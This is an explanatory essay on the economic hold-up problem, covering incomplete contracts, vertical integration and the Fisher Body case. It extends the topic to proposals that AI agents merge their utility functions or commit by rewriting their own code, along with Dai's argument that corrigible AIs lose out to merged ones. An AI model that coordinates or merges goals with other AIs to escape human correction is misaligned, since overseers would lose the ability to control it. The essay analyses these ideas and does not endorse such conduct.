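# Merging AI Objectives and Vertical Integration as Answers to Hold-Up

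## Hold-up, and why two kinds of merger are proposed against it

In the economics of contracts, hold-up occurs when one party spends money or effort on something that pays off only if a particular partner cooperates, and the partner then demands a larger share of the proceeds. According to Che and Sákovics's *The Hold-up Problem*, the problem arises when the partner can expropriate part of the return after the investment is made. Economists also use the term for underinvestment beforehand, when a party that expects such a demand invests too little or nothing.

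The classic remedy for hold-up is vertical integration, which brings a supplier and its customer under one owner. Since 2008 a few writers on AI have suggested that AI agents have a remedy of their own, which is to merge their goals.

Hold-up starts with a relationship-specific investment, which is worth more inside one relationship than outside it. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its car-body plants in 1919 to supply General Motors. Because car bodies do not sell on an open market where any buyer will do, Fisher could not have switched those plants to another carmaker at once and without cost if General Motors had walked away. The specific part of the investment was the value the plants would lose without General Motors as a customer, and General Motors could threaten Fisher with that loss.

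A contract is the obvious protection against hold-up, but it can leave out something that later matters. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract setting the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant would have to pay a great deal to haul coal from anywhere else.

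Such a contract is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some possible situations, or some actions in them, unspecified. This is the everyday sense of the term, because Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, warns that the research literature has no clear definition. Some gaps arise because the parties didn't foresee a situation, and others because no court could verify something both parties can see, such as how much effort one of them made.

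### A worked example

Suppose party A chooses a level of investment, x, and pays x² for it. The investment yields a return of 8x, but only if party B cooperates. B spends nothing. Both parties can see x and the return, but no court can verify either, so they cannot write a contract that depends on either.

The pair does best by choosing x to maximize the surplus, 8x − x². A small increase in x returns 8 per unit and costs 2x per unit, so more investment is worthwhile until 2x reaches 8, at x = 4. The return is then 32, the cost is 16 and the surplus is 16.

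But A has to invest before they bargain, so A has spent the x² whether or not they reach a deal. The split depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets from then on if there is no deal. Here it is zero for both, because B withholds cooperation and there is no return. A deal is therefore worth the whole 8x, and if they split that gain equally, each takes 4x. (Schmitz gets the same division by letting chance decide, with even odds, which of the two makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.) Because the x² is already spent, they split the return rather than the surplus, and A bears the whole cost.

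A can foresee this, so it expects to net 4x − x². The marginal cost of investment is still 2x, but the marginal return to A is now only 4, so A stops at x = 2. The return is 16 and the cost is 4, for a surplus of 12. Each side receives half the return, so B gets 8 and A nets 4 after paying for the investment. The total surplus is 4 less than it could have been.

The loss occurs because A foresees the split. If A naively expected to keep the whole return, it would invest 4 at a cost of 16. The split would then give each party 16, leaving A with nothing after its costs and B with 16, but the pair as a whole would lose nothing. An A that foresees the split invests only 2. Between 2 and 4, every extra bit of investment still brings in more than it costs, but A pays all of the cost and keeps half of the return.

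Afterwards, B tells no lies and breaks no promise, and the two reach a deal at once. Klein objects to the economist Oliver Williamson's description of such behaviour as self-interest "with guile". On Klein's account, a hold-up needs only an event that the contract does not cover and a reputation not valuable enough to stop one side from exploiting that event.

The equal split is only an assumption, and Schmitz notes that no accepted theory predicts how the parties will bargain. Other splits give other losses:

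| A's share of the return | A's choice of x | Total surplus | A nets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a quarter | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| half | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| three quarters | 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| all | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

B gets the most when A and B split the gains equally. If B can bargain for more than half, it ends up with less, because A anticipates this and invests less. If B could take everything, A would invest nothing and B would get nothing.

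The example also assumes a single investment and a single round of bargaining. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (2001), Che and Sákovics studied parties who can keep investing while they bargain, and found that hold-up need not lead to underinvestment when both are patient enough. So the loss of 4 in this one-shot relationship does not generalize to all partnerships.

### Haggling afterwards and underinvestment before

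The example contains only one of the two harms that economists blame on hold-up. The other is the cost of haggling, which includes lawyers, delays, and the worse arrangements people put up with while they argue. Suppose settling the split used up 3 units, shared equally. A would still choose x = 2, since a fixed cost doesn't change the return on an extra unit of investment, but the surplus would fall from 12 to 9.

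In Klein's account, Fisher Body had one dispute with General Motors that mainly transferred money and another that made production less efficient. In 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to put new body plants next to its assembly plants, which their contract had not foreseen. Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to pay for half of the new capital. The contract priced bodies at cost plus a margin meant to reward Fisher for its own capital, so the change moved a large sum from General Motors to Fisher. But Fisher built every new plant from 1922 to 1924 where General Motors wanted it, so the dispute caused no waste in the location of the plants. In 1925 and 1926 the two companies deadlocked over a new plant for Buick in Flint, and during the deadlock Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit, which was less efficient. Klein acknowledges that the facts are still debated. Ronald Coase,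 his main opponent in that debate, thought that concern for future business usually keeps such behaviour in check.

Underinvestment is harder to see because it consists of investments nobody made. In Hart's example, the power plant's owner might build it equally far from several mines, pay more for transport every year, and never have a dispute. The formal models Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore include only this harm. They assume that both parties know the same things and bargain without waste, so all of the loss comes from investment decisions made beforehand. Hart considers the absence of wasteful haggling a significant limitation of the theory.

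A remedy could remove one harm without removing the other. If the two parties settled every dispute instantly, they would save the 3 units lost to haggling, but A would still invest 2.

### Why B cannot simply promise

Both parties would gain from a promise that B was bound to keep. Suppose A pays B a fee of 10 at the start, and B promises to cooperate later at no further charge. If the promise holds, A keeps the whole return, invests 4 and nets 6 after the fee, while B has 10. Each is 2 better off than under the equal split.

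If the contract is incomplete, B may be able to keep every word of the promise and still hold A up. "Cooperate" has to mean something definite, and the coal mine did deliver coal, even though it was high in ash. If the contract never described the action A needs, the parties have to make a new deal to get it, so a strict ban on new deals would leave the power plant burning high-ash coal permanently. A binding promise can even enable the party it protects to hold up the party that made it. Before Fisher expanded in 1919, General Motors promised to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years so that Fisher need not fear losing its customer. When the unforeseen request came in 1922, General Motors could not turn to another supplier.

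The other weakness is enforcement. Contract theorists have designed agreements for cases where the parties can see what a court cannot. In one that Schmitz describes, both parties report the good's cost and its value to the buyer to the court after the investment. If the reports match, they trade at a price that gives the investor the full gain. If the reports differ, there is no trade and no payment. Honest reporting is then each side's best response if the other is honest, and the investor has an incentive to invest the right amount.

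The penalty is not credible if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose A has invested 4 and the reports differ. The contract then requires both parties to give up an available return of 32. They would both rather cancel the contract and share the money, and it is hard to see who would stop them. Knowing this in advance, neither takes the penalty seriously. Schmitz reports that theorists disagree about how far parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, and that the answer depends on the kind of investment. If the spending lowers the investor's own costs, a simple fixed-price contract can bring about the best level of investment even though the parties may renegotiate. But no initial contract can do so if the spending raises the value to the partner and the two renegotiate by equal split.

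Hart concedes that in theory, fully rational parties could often use such schemes to escape hold-up. He says he knows of no case where anyone has used Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's version, the most developed, and he concludes that real people are not fully rational. That explanation may not apply to AI agents, which could perhaps write and follow contracts that people don't.

### Committed demands

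A can do worse than an equal split. Suppose A has invested 2, at a cost of 4, so that a return of 16 is at stake. B announces that it will take 15 or refuse to cooperate, and has made itself unable to back down. A can accept 1 or get nothing. The 4 is gone either way, so A accepts and finishes 3 worse off than if it had never met B. Hart relies on the same logic when he has the power plant offer the mine a price barely above cost just before a deadline. The mine's owner may threaten to refuse, but at the last moment does better by accepting a tiny profit than by getting nothing.

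The same logic works in reverse. If A commits first to taking 15, B settles for 1. The outcome depends on who commits first, which is the subject of *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), an informal essay about advanced AI. It concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how the present situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand when refusing would leave it worse off, unless it cares enough about its reputation with others. An agent therefore gains by committing early enough that the other side learns of the commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find this easier than people do, since they might bind themselves by altering their own code.

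Racing to commit is dangerous because A and B might each commit to taking 10 of the 16 before learning what the other has done, in which case there is no deal and A loses its 4. Kokotajlo presents the argument as a set of strong claims "weakly held", and it applies only to agents of the kind he defines. An agent with a settled policy of rejecting lopsided offers would not give in, so others would gain little by committing first against it.

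Hold-up and committed demands are closely related, but a committed demand can occur without hold-up. If B had committed before the investment to demanding a flat fee of 15 and nothing more, A would still have chosen x = 4 and netted 1. B would have taken nearly all of the surplus without shrinking it. The surplus shrinks when B makes its demand after A has invested and the demand rises with the return, because B then takes part of the return on each further unit that A invests.

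### One owner, or one objective

For firms, the remedy is to put both sides under one owner. If the power plant's owner buys the mine, he can order low-ash coal instead of bargaining for it, and he can build next to the mine without worrying about later demands for better terms.

For AI agents, the proposal to merge comes from Dai (2008), *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Each agent has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value the agent maximizes. In the worked example, each party's utility function was its own net gain. Dai observes that two AIs that want to cooperate can trade or merge, just as two corporations can. For the AIs, merging would mean something like building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. Dai never mentions hold-up, but he lists bargaining and contract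 enforcement among the costs of trading, and hold-up causes its losses through both. He also thinks AIs would gain more from merging than corporations would, because a merged corporation still bears the costs of having managers and employees whose interests differ from its owners', while a merged AI would not.

Dai introduces the merging of utility functions by way of vertical integration, but the two remedies change different things. Buying the mine gives the power plant's owner the right to decide what the mine digs, while the mine's manager still wants whatever she wanted before. Merging two utility functions would change what the agent in charge wants. It is an open question whether merging gets A to invest 4 for the same reason that common ownership might, or for a different reason with its own difficulties.

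## What vertical integration changes between two firms

According to the older explanation, common ownership prevents hold-up by removing the second owner, so nobody is left to demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a printing press. Its owner installs it for one publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day, which just covers the $1,500 a day it costs to run and the $4,000 a day the machine costs when spread over its life. Once the press is in place, the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore plead hard times and cut the rent to a little over $3,500, and the owner will do better by accepting than by changing customers.

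The $2,000 a day at risk is an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one partner, who can therefore seize it. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs, so $3,000 a day would be at risk.

Because a newspaper can't skip an edition, the press owner can also pressure the publisher by claiming breakdowns or threatening to remove the press. The threat works even if carrying it out would be illegal, because the newspaper would suffer long before a court acted. The publisher may keep standby presses as protection, though it would not otherwise want them.

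If the publisher owns the press, it pays the rent to itself. The press operator is now an employee, so the publisher can fire him for neglecting the machine without first proving a breach of contract. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) summarizes a legal point made by Oliver Williamson, the other main theorist behind this transaction-cost account. Courts will hear a dispute between two companies about price or quality, but they generally refuse to hear the same dispute between two divisions of one company, which leaves the final decision to management.

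Klein and colleagues assume that as assets become more specific, the cost of contracting usually rises faster than the cost of running a larger firm. They don't claim that integration is always cheaper. The printing trade fits this fairly well. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because they can plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the United States. Magazine publishers fall in between and tend to use outside printers on long contracts.

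### The self-interested employee

Suppose the publisher buys the press and keeps its former owner on to run it. He has the same knowledge as before and cares just as much about his own income. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that nobody had explained why he should behave better as an "equally self-interested employee". They also doubted that the purchase would let the publisher see more of what he does. They argued that if an employer can audit a subsidiary, a customer can arrange the same audit of an independent supplier.

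Their second objection was that a theory that explains only the benefits of integration cannot explain why separate firms exist. If integration only ever reduced transaction costs, a company could buy its supplier, keep the old contract price as an internal price, and pay the former owner the subsidiary's whole profit. Everyone would be at least as well off as before, so companies could go on merging without limit.

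Klein and colleagues had seen part of the difficulty. They noted that integration does not completely avoid contracting problems. An employee with a special ability to maintain the press might still cheat its new owner because, in their view, the publisher had bought the machine but not the skill. They set this case aside to concentrate on machines, but it matters a good deal for what follows.

Grossman and Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever holds the residual control rights, which cover everything that contracts leave out. A contract can give someone else specific rights over the asset, such as the right to a certain number of copies from a press. If a book sells unexpectedly well and the contract says nothing about a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether to run one. On this view, a firm is the set of assets it owns, whether its workers are called employees or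 contractors.

### How ownership affects investment

In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers of two firms start by signing a contract. It can settle only who owns which assets and what one manager pays the other for them. Each manager then makes a relationship-specific investment that no court can verify, such as the effort to set up a well-run plant. Later it becomes clear which decisions matter. In the coal example, ash turns out to matter, and whoever owns the mine decides where to dig.

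By this time both managers can describe the decision exactly, so they can make a new contract about it. Since bargaining is costless in this model, they always put the assets to their best joint use, whoever owns them. Ownership determines only what each manager would get if they failed to agree. Each receives that amount plus half of what the agreement adds.

This distorts the investments made earlier. Half of a manager's return from investing a little more depends on what the investment would be worth if the two managers failed to agree, and half on what it is worth when they do. The possibility of disagreement therefore affects how much he invests, even though they always agree in the end. If the original contract could have fixed the later decisions, each manager would have invested the right amount and ownership would not have mattered.

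### An example with two investors

Now suppose that B also invests in the one-investor example. A invests x at a cost of x², and B invests y at a cost of y². If the two cooperate, their investments return 8x + 8y, and they get the largest surplus, 32, when each invests 4.

If cooperation breaks down, the share of its investment's value that an investor keeps depends on which assets it owns. An investor that owns only its own firm's assets can carry on alone and keep half the value. An investor that owns both firms' assets can put someone else in charge of the other firm's assets and keep all of it. An investor that owns neither firm's assets has nothing to work with and keeps none.

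Under separate ownership, A gets 4x and B gets 4y without a deal. A deal adds another 4x + 4y, which they share equally, so A ends up with 6x + 2y. A therefore gains 6 from each extra unit it invests, and stops where the marginal cost, 2x, reaches 6, at x = 3. B likewise chooses y = 3. The total return is 48, the costs are 9 each, and the surplus is 30.

If A owns everything, A can fall back on 8x and B on nothing, so the deal adds only 8y, the value of B's investment, which they split equally. A gets 8x + 4y and B gets 4y. A therefore invests the ideal 4, while B invests only 2. The return is again 48, but the costs are now 16 and 4, so the surplus falls to 28. A is completely safe from hold-up, but B is just as exposed to it as A was when A was the only investor.

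The result changes if B's investment matters less. Suppose each unit yields only 2, so the ideal y is 1 and the largest possible surplus is 17. The table shows both cases and leaves out any price paid for the assets.

| Yield of B's investment | Owner of the assets | A invests | B invests | Surplus | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per unit | each owns its own | 3 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
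| 8 per unit | A owns both | 4 | 2 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 8 per unit | B owns both | 2 | 4 | 28 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 per unit | each owns its own | 3 | 0.75 | 15.94 | 9.38 | 6.56 |
| 2 per unit | A owns both | 4 | 0.5 | 16.75 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 per unit | B owns both | 2 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

When both investments yield 8, A would gain 9 by owning B's assets and B would lose 11 by giving them up, so no sale price would suit both. When B's investment yields 2, A would gain about 7.13 and B would lose about 6.31, so any price between those amounts would suit both. A sale becomes possible when B's yield falls below about 4.6 per unit, because the better protection of A's investment then outweighs the damage to B's.

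Grossman and Hart reach the same general conclusion, that control should go to the party whose investment matters much more, and that the firms should stay separate if both investments matter. They add that an owner can't credibly promise to limit its interference in a subsidiary to cases where it helps both sides, because residual rights are powers that nobody could list in advance.

The example is more favorable to integration than their model in one respect. If talks failed, an owner of both plants might use B's plant in a way that brings A more but hurts B badly. Suppose this would make each unit of A's investment worth 10 to A. A's reward for an extra unit would then be 9, halfway between 10 and 8, and A would invest 4.5, which is more than the ideal. The surplus from A's investment would be 15.75 instead of 16. So in their model, common ownership can produce less than the ideal surplus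 even when only the owner's investment matters.

A and B each want only their own income, both before and after the purchase. When the purchase helps, it does so by changing what each of them can fall back on. Grossman and Hart describe one situation in which ownership does more than this. If the owner can replace the other manager with an equally skilled one and collect the whole return of that business, the owner "will face the social objective function", meaning that its own income and the joint return rise together. But a manager who expects to lose the return has little reason to invest, so the arrangement gives the ideal result only if that manager's investment is unimportant.

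Ownership may also give a buyer very little. Grossman and Hart imagine a client who buys a one-lawyer firm. If he wants a special service from the lawyer, he may be no more able to get it than when she worked for herself.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body is the standard example of a company integrating to escape hold-up, but economists still disagree about whether any hold-up occurred. When the two companies signed their ten-year contract in 1919, General Motors also bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares. Those shares went into a trust that could vote only if all four trustees agreed, and two trustees came from Fisher's side. The six Fisher brothers therefore kept control until the trust expired in October 1924. General Motors bought the remaining 40 percent in 1926.

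Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, argues that the contract worked until demand grew too large for it. General Motors' output rose by 42 percent in 1925 and 48 percent in 1926. Cars with closed bodies, Fisher's speciality, went from 43 percent of industry sales in 1924 to 72 percent in 1926. The cost-plus contract paid Fisher its variable cost plus a margin of 17.6 percent. Fisher refused to build the Buick plant in Flint, which spared it a capital cost it could not bill to General Motors and meant it could charge the margin on the cost of shipping bodies the 57 miles from Detroit.

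Klein interprets this refusal to build as a bargaining position that paid off in the price of the last 40 percent. He cites Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors at the time and testified in the 1950s that buying the rest of Fisher was "a must". But Klein also grants that Fisher had reason to be careful. A plant in Flint would have been badly placed to serve other carmakers, and the contract had only about four years left. After that, General Motors could have held up Fisher.

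Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, denies that any hold-up occurred. Much of the article disputes a stronger claim in Klein's earlier work, that Fisher built its plants far from General Motors' factories. Coase finds that nearly all the plants opened from 1922 to 1925 were close by. Klein now agrees about the years up to 1924, which leaves Flint as the main point of dispute. Coase thinks that Sloan was complaining about who should pay for new plants, and that customers normally paid for equipment only they could use. Fisher also had other customers whom it could supply more cheaply from Detroit. And by 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board and executive committee, so it is odd to suppose that they were deliberately raising the company's costs.

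Klein answers that General Motors had already financed at least three of Fisher's plants, so a dispute over money alone should not have blocked this one. That is fair, but Freeland raises a harder problem. Once the voting trust expired, General Motors could have used its 60 percent to order the plant built. The brothers' bonuses also now depended on General Motors' results, so they had little to gain by overcharging it. General Motors may have been afraid to overrule the brothers because it badly wanted to keep them. If so, it was vulnerable because they were free to leave, and buying more shares would not change that.

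Freeland thinks General Motors bought Fisher Body mainly to keep the Fisher brothers and to settle how to finance new plants. It also wanted to design bodies and chassis together and to stop its rivals from using Fisher's capacity. The purchase did settle whether to build a body plant in Flint. One opened there in November 1926, and the Detroit plant closed the following year.

The brothers, however, kept the body business apart from the rest of General Motors, and eight years later hardly anyone else in the company knew how to run it. Sloan had allowed this because he thought he would lose their goodwill if he gave them orders. The brothers lost most of their fortune in the Depression, and in March 1934 they threatened to leave together unless they received an option to buy General Motors shares at the current price of $40. They had first asked for 200,000 shares and settled for 100,000.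 When lawyers advised that the company could not legally grant the option, senior executives of General Motors and of its largest shareholder, Du Pont, granted it from their own shares. A letter from that May records that most of the executives present thought the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

Freeland concludes that integration made General Motors more exposed to the brothers than before. His evidence for the hold-up of 1934 is good, and better than Klein's for 1925, but it is less certain that General Motors had been less exposed in earlier years. By Freeland's own account, the company already feared in 1924 that the brothers would leave, and gave them a generous share in its bonus plan to prevent it. Independent body makers largely disappeared after the purchase, which left General Motors with fewer alternatives, but the brothers' knowledge had always given them bargaining power. The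 case shows more clearly that the purchase did not transfer that knowledge, just as buying a law firm does not transfer the lawyer's. Klein had earlier suggested that the knowledge was spread across a team too large to leave together, but the events of 1934 are evidence against this.

In *Fisher Body revisited*, Roider (2006) agrees with Klein that the surge in demand was important, and explains why with a model of the same family as Grossman and Hart's. While demand was steady, separate ownership and an exclusive contract gave Fisher a strong reason to invest. When demand jumped, Fisher's investments became worth much more to General Motors, which could then claim a larger share of their return by renegotiating. This weakened Fisher's incentive to invest, and it became better for General Motors to own the plants and do the investing. In this version, Fisher refused to build in Flint because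 it expected General Motors to hold it up. Because Roider designed the model to fit the case, it shows that Klein's sequence of events makes economic sense but not whether it happened.

### Evidence from other industries

Klein cites surveys by Paul Joskow, by Howard Shelanski and Peter Klein, and by Keith Crocker and Scott Masten, published between 1988 and 1996. He reports that many of the studies they cover found vertical integration alongside specific investments, in widely varying circumstances. This supports the view that the danger of hold-up matters, but we learn little from it about how ownership reduces that danger. The transaction-cost account predicts this pattern because specific assets give a partner more to seize, while Grossman and Hart's model makes a prediction only once we know whose investment matters most.

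Specific assets do not always lead to a merger. Coase describes A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames, mainly for General Motors, in a highly automated plant. The plant had much equipment that suited only General Motors' cars, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. Businessmen told Coase in 1932 that customers often bought the special equipment and left it in the supplier's factory. Coase counts this as a solution by contract. By Grossman and Hart's definition it is also a small act of integration, because the customer owns the asset that could be used against it.

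Grossman and Hart applied their theory to American insurance, where the important asset is the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer, but if the insurance company owns it, an agent who leaves loses the clients. Agents invest by serving clients well enough to get them to renew, and are rewarded later through commissions on the renewals. A company that owns the list can reduce that reward, for instance by raising its prices in the agent's region. So agents should own the list where renewal depends heavily on their effort.

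The figures are broadly consistent with the prediction. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which comes up for renewal often, but about 12 percent for life insurance, where clients seldom switch. The same pattern appears within life insurance. About 46 percent of agents said they frequently used outside companies for term policies, which clients must renew every few years, compared with 19 percent for whole-life policies. Frequent use of outside companies suggests that agents owned their lists.

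These comparisons cover a few kinds of insurance that differ in many ways, and nobody measured the agents' effort. The economist Howard Marvel had already offered another explanation, that when a company's advertising brings in customers, agents tied to that company can't switch them to a rival that advertises less. Grossman and Hart argue against him at length but concede that a modified version of his argument could supplement theirs.

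A closer test is difficult because, as Antràs (2013) explains in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, the theory's predictions depend on how much each party would gain from investing slightly more, which researchers generally cannot observe. They also rarely have good data on who owns whom. Ownership data are better for international trade, because American import records show whether the buyer and the seller belong to related companies. These records provide hundreds of thousands of observations a year on how common integration is for each product and country. They do not measure the returns to investment, and Antràs admits that trade economists have made little progress on that problem.

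## What it means for AI agents to merge their objectives

After General Motors bought the rest of Fisher Body, the Fisher brothers still had the same goals as before, and eight years later they used their position against the company. The merger that Dai proposed for AIs would leave no agent with separate goals to pursue in this way.

In his message of 16 July 2008, Dai lists bargaining, enforcement and missed deals among the costs of trading. Deals can be missed because one side knows something that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs, but a merged corporation has agency costs for as long as it exists, because its managers and employees have interests of their own.

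Two AIs face the same costs if they trade. Dai argues that if they merge, each only has to check once, while they are building the new AI, that it will pursue the agreed goal. He thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

Suppose trading as separate parties costs a pair 3 a year. If merging would bring agency costs of 4 a year, two corporations do better to stay separate. If two AIs can merge after a single check that costs 30, they break even after ten years and gain 3 each year after that. Even a very expensive check pays for itself if the relationship lasts long enough. But this depends on the new AI keeping the goal its builders gave it. If they had to repeat the check every year, they would have a recurring cost much like a corporation's agency costs.

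### The definition and the singleton conjecture

If the original utility functions are U_A and U_B, the new AI maximizes the expected value of

U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The two AIs transfer all their information and physical assets to it, so it can choose among everything their combined resources make possible. For specialists, Dai adds that the merger also combines the two AIs' priors, the probabilities each assigned to events before seeing any evidence.

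This formula applies only to agents that have utility functions, and Dai had argued earlier that intelligence is not the same as maximizing something. He tentatively suggests that an AI might first deal with the goals that do not fit the formula, such as answering philosophical questions, and that pursuing its remaining goals might then amount to maximization.

If any two AIs gain by merging, the resulting AI should gain by merging with a third, and so on. Dai conjectured that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. This would require every AI to prefer joining to staying out, on terms that the others accept. But within two months, Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AIs may reject every merger that would produce a rational AI.

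### Joint construction

The message did not explain how two AIs could check a third. Tim Freeman, who discussed these questions on the same mailing list, had a procedure for the related problem of how an AI, A, can prove to a stranger, B, what code it runs. Showing B some code proves little, because A may be running something else. In Freeman's procedure, A builds its own replacement from scratch while B watches. A then shuts down and leaves its resources to the replacement. B knows what code the replacement runs because B watched it being built.

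Dai noticed that the same procedure allows a merger. The two AIs agree on the replacement's code beforehand, and B also shuts down and hands over its resources. He called the technology "secure joint construction".

Dai's design protects whichever side hands over its resources first from betrayal by the other. The new AI is coded to carry out the cooperative plan only if both sides transfer their resources. If only one side, A, does so, the new AI acts exactly as A would have acted alone, so A loses nothing by going first. The design is still a sketch, and Dai openly assumed that the necessary technology would exist.

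He proposed joint construction only as a way to enforce whatever the AIs had agreed, as courts would. He left the bargaining, in which the two AIs must settle on w, as a separate problem.

### The value handshake

*The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a speculative essay published on April Fools' Day, illustrates the idea with an example and gives a rule for the weights. In the example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet.

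Alexander suggests that instead of fighting, the two AIs rewrite themselves as one AI that shares both sets of values in proportion to their strength. He calls this a values handshake. If the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the new AI makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Fighting is pointless if both can predict the result. In a war, each would also risk total defeat and spend resources on weapons. The winner might be too weak to resist someone else, and the loser might destroy everything in revenge.

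Alexander gives two reasons why merging goals is better than dividing the universe and keeping separate goals. The merged AI would present a united front to any third party, and it could put each resource to its best use without trading.

A numerical example shows the gain from better use. Suppose there are 100 units of iron and 100 of brass. A unit of iron makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a unit of brass makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. In the table, the paperclip AI starts with 60 units of each metal and the thumbtack AI with 40, except in the last row, where they merge.

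| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the metals and never trade | 180 | 120 |
| Divide, then swap 30 brass for 40 iron | 230 | 140 |
| Divide, then swap 60 brass for 40 iron | 200 | 200 |
| Merge with weights of 60-40 | 200 | 200 |

Either swap leaves both AIs better off than no trade, and one of the swaps produces exactly what the merged AI does, so separate AIs don't have to waste anything. But the paperclip AI prefers to give up 30 units of brass and the thumbtack AI wants 60, so they could still haggle. The merged AI avoids this dispute because it has a single objective, 0.6 times the paperclips plus 0.4 times the thumbtacks, which it maximizes by making paperclips from all the iron and thumbtacks from all the brass.

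Alexander's mix and Dai's formula also give different results in this example. The weights were 60-40, but the output was 200 of each. At 70-30, the merged AI would turn the brass into paperclips as well, making 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks, whereas the thumbtack AI could have made 90 thumbtacks from a 30 percent share of the metals. A weight is therefore not a share of the output. The two are equal if each AI cares about proportional increases, so that the merged AI maximizes 0.6 times the logarithm of the paperclips plus 0.4 times the logarithm of the thumbtacks. With a single metal equally good for both products, it would then use exactly 60 percent for paperclips. To predict what an AI merged "in proportion to strength" will do, we also need to know the shape of the two utility functions.

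### Later uses of the idea

Dai (2019) returned to mergers in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* to discuss their consequences. Dai thinks it likely that AIs will coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions.

Dai first responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who compares the arrival of highly capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer and mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, people could live comfortably on what they own, so Hanson wants today's legal institutions to survive. Dai replies that this project is futile because AIs that can merge will not need laws among themselves. His reply is strongest if all the AIs merge into one, since several large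 blocs might still want laws to govern their relations.

The post also raises a problem for AI safety. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. Dai argues that a corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, corrigible AIs would be at a disadvantage. Two AIs that answer to the same people in the same way would not have this problem, so how serious it is depends on how many different overseers there are.

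People still discuss the idea. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes an American and a Chinese AI designing a successor together, and the post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November of that year, links to Dai's 2019 argument. Others are working on ways for AIs to cooperate without merging. The case for mergers still consists of arguments and thought experiments.

### What happens to the original agents

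When two agents merge by creating a joint successor, both shut down. Their goals remain only as terms in the successor's utility function, and neither agent can later try to undo the deal or reclaim its assets.

In mutual self-modification, both agents keep running and keep their own assets, but they change their objectives. Dai suggested it for minds that can't merge but can alter themselves. They would agree to maximize a combined objective function, and he expected this to work as well as a merger if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. He recognized that this process could stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups remain, they have no third party to trust. Alexander's two AIs also modify themselves in this way if each installs the agreed program on its own machines, although he describes the result as a single superintelligence.

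An agent can have reason to give up its own goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. A paperclip AI will agree to merge if it expects more paperclips from two AIs that share a 60-40 mix of their original goals than from two rivals. Afterwards it judges everything by the merged goal, so if it was wrong about the number of paperclips, it will no longer mind in the way it once would have.

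Agents can also adopt part of each other's goals. Suppose A maximizes U_A + k·U_B and B maximizes U_B + k·U_A, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, A will do B a favor that lowers U_A by 3 and raises U_B by 8, because A counts B's gain as 4. A will refuse if the same favor lowers U_A by 5, even though the pair would be 3 better off. At k = 1, both agents maximize the same function, which is a full merger with equal weights. At smaller positive values of k, their conflict of interest is weaker than it would be without shared goals, but they can still disagree over how to divide things because each agent prefers a unit for itself to a unit for the other.

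### Arrangements that resemble a merger

An enforceable treaty changes what agents do without changing what they want. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses AIs that could commit to such treaties, for instance by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An AI could commit to cooperating if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy.

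Each AI in such a treaty would still rather betray the other and get away with it. If the treaty leaves something out, each will fill the gap to suit itself, as the owner of the coal mine did with high-ash coal. A merged AI would instead consult a utility function that ranks every outcome, including ones nobody foresaw. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers share Kokotajlo's worry that AIs able to commit themselves could lock in incompatible demands.

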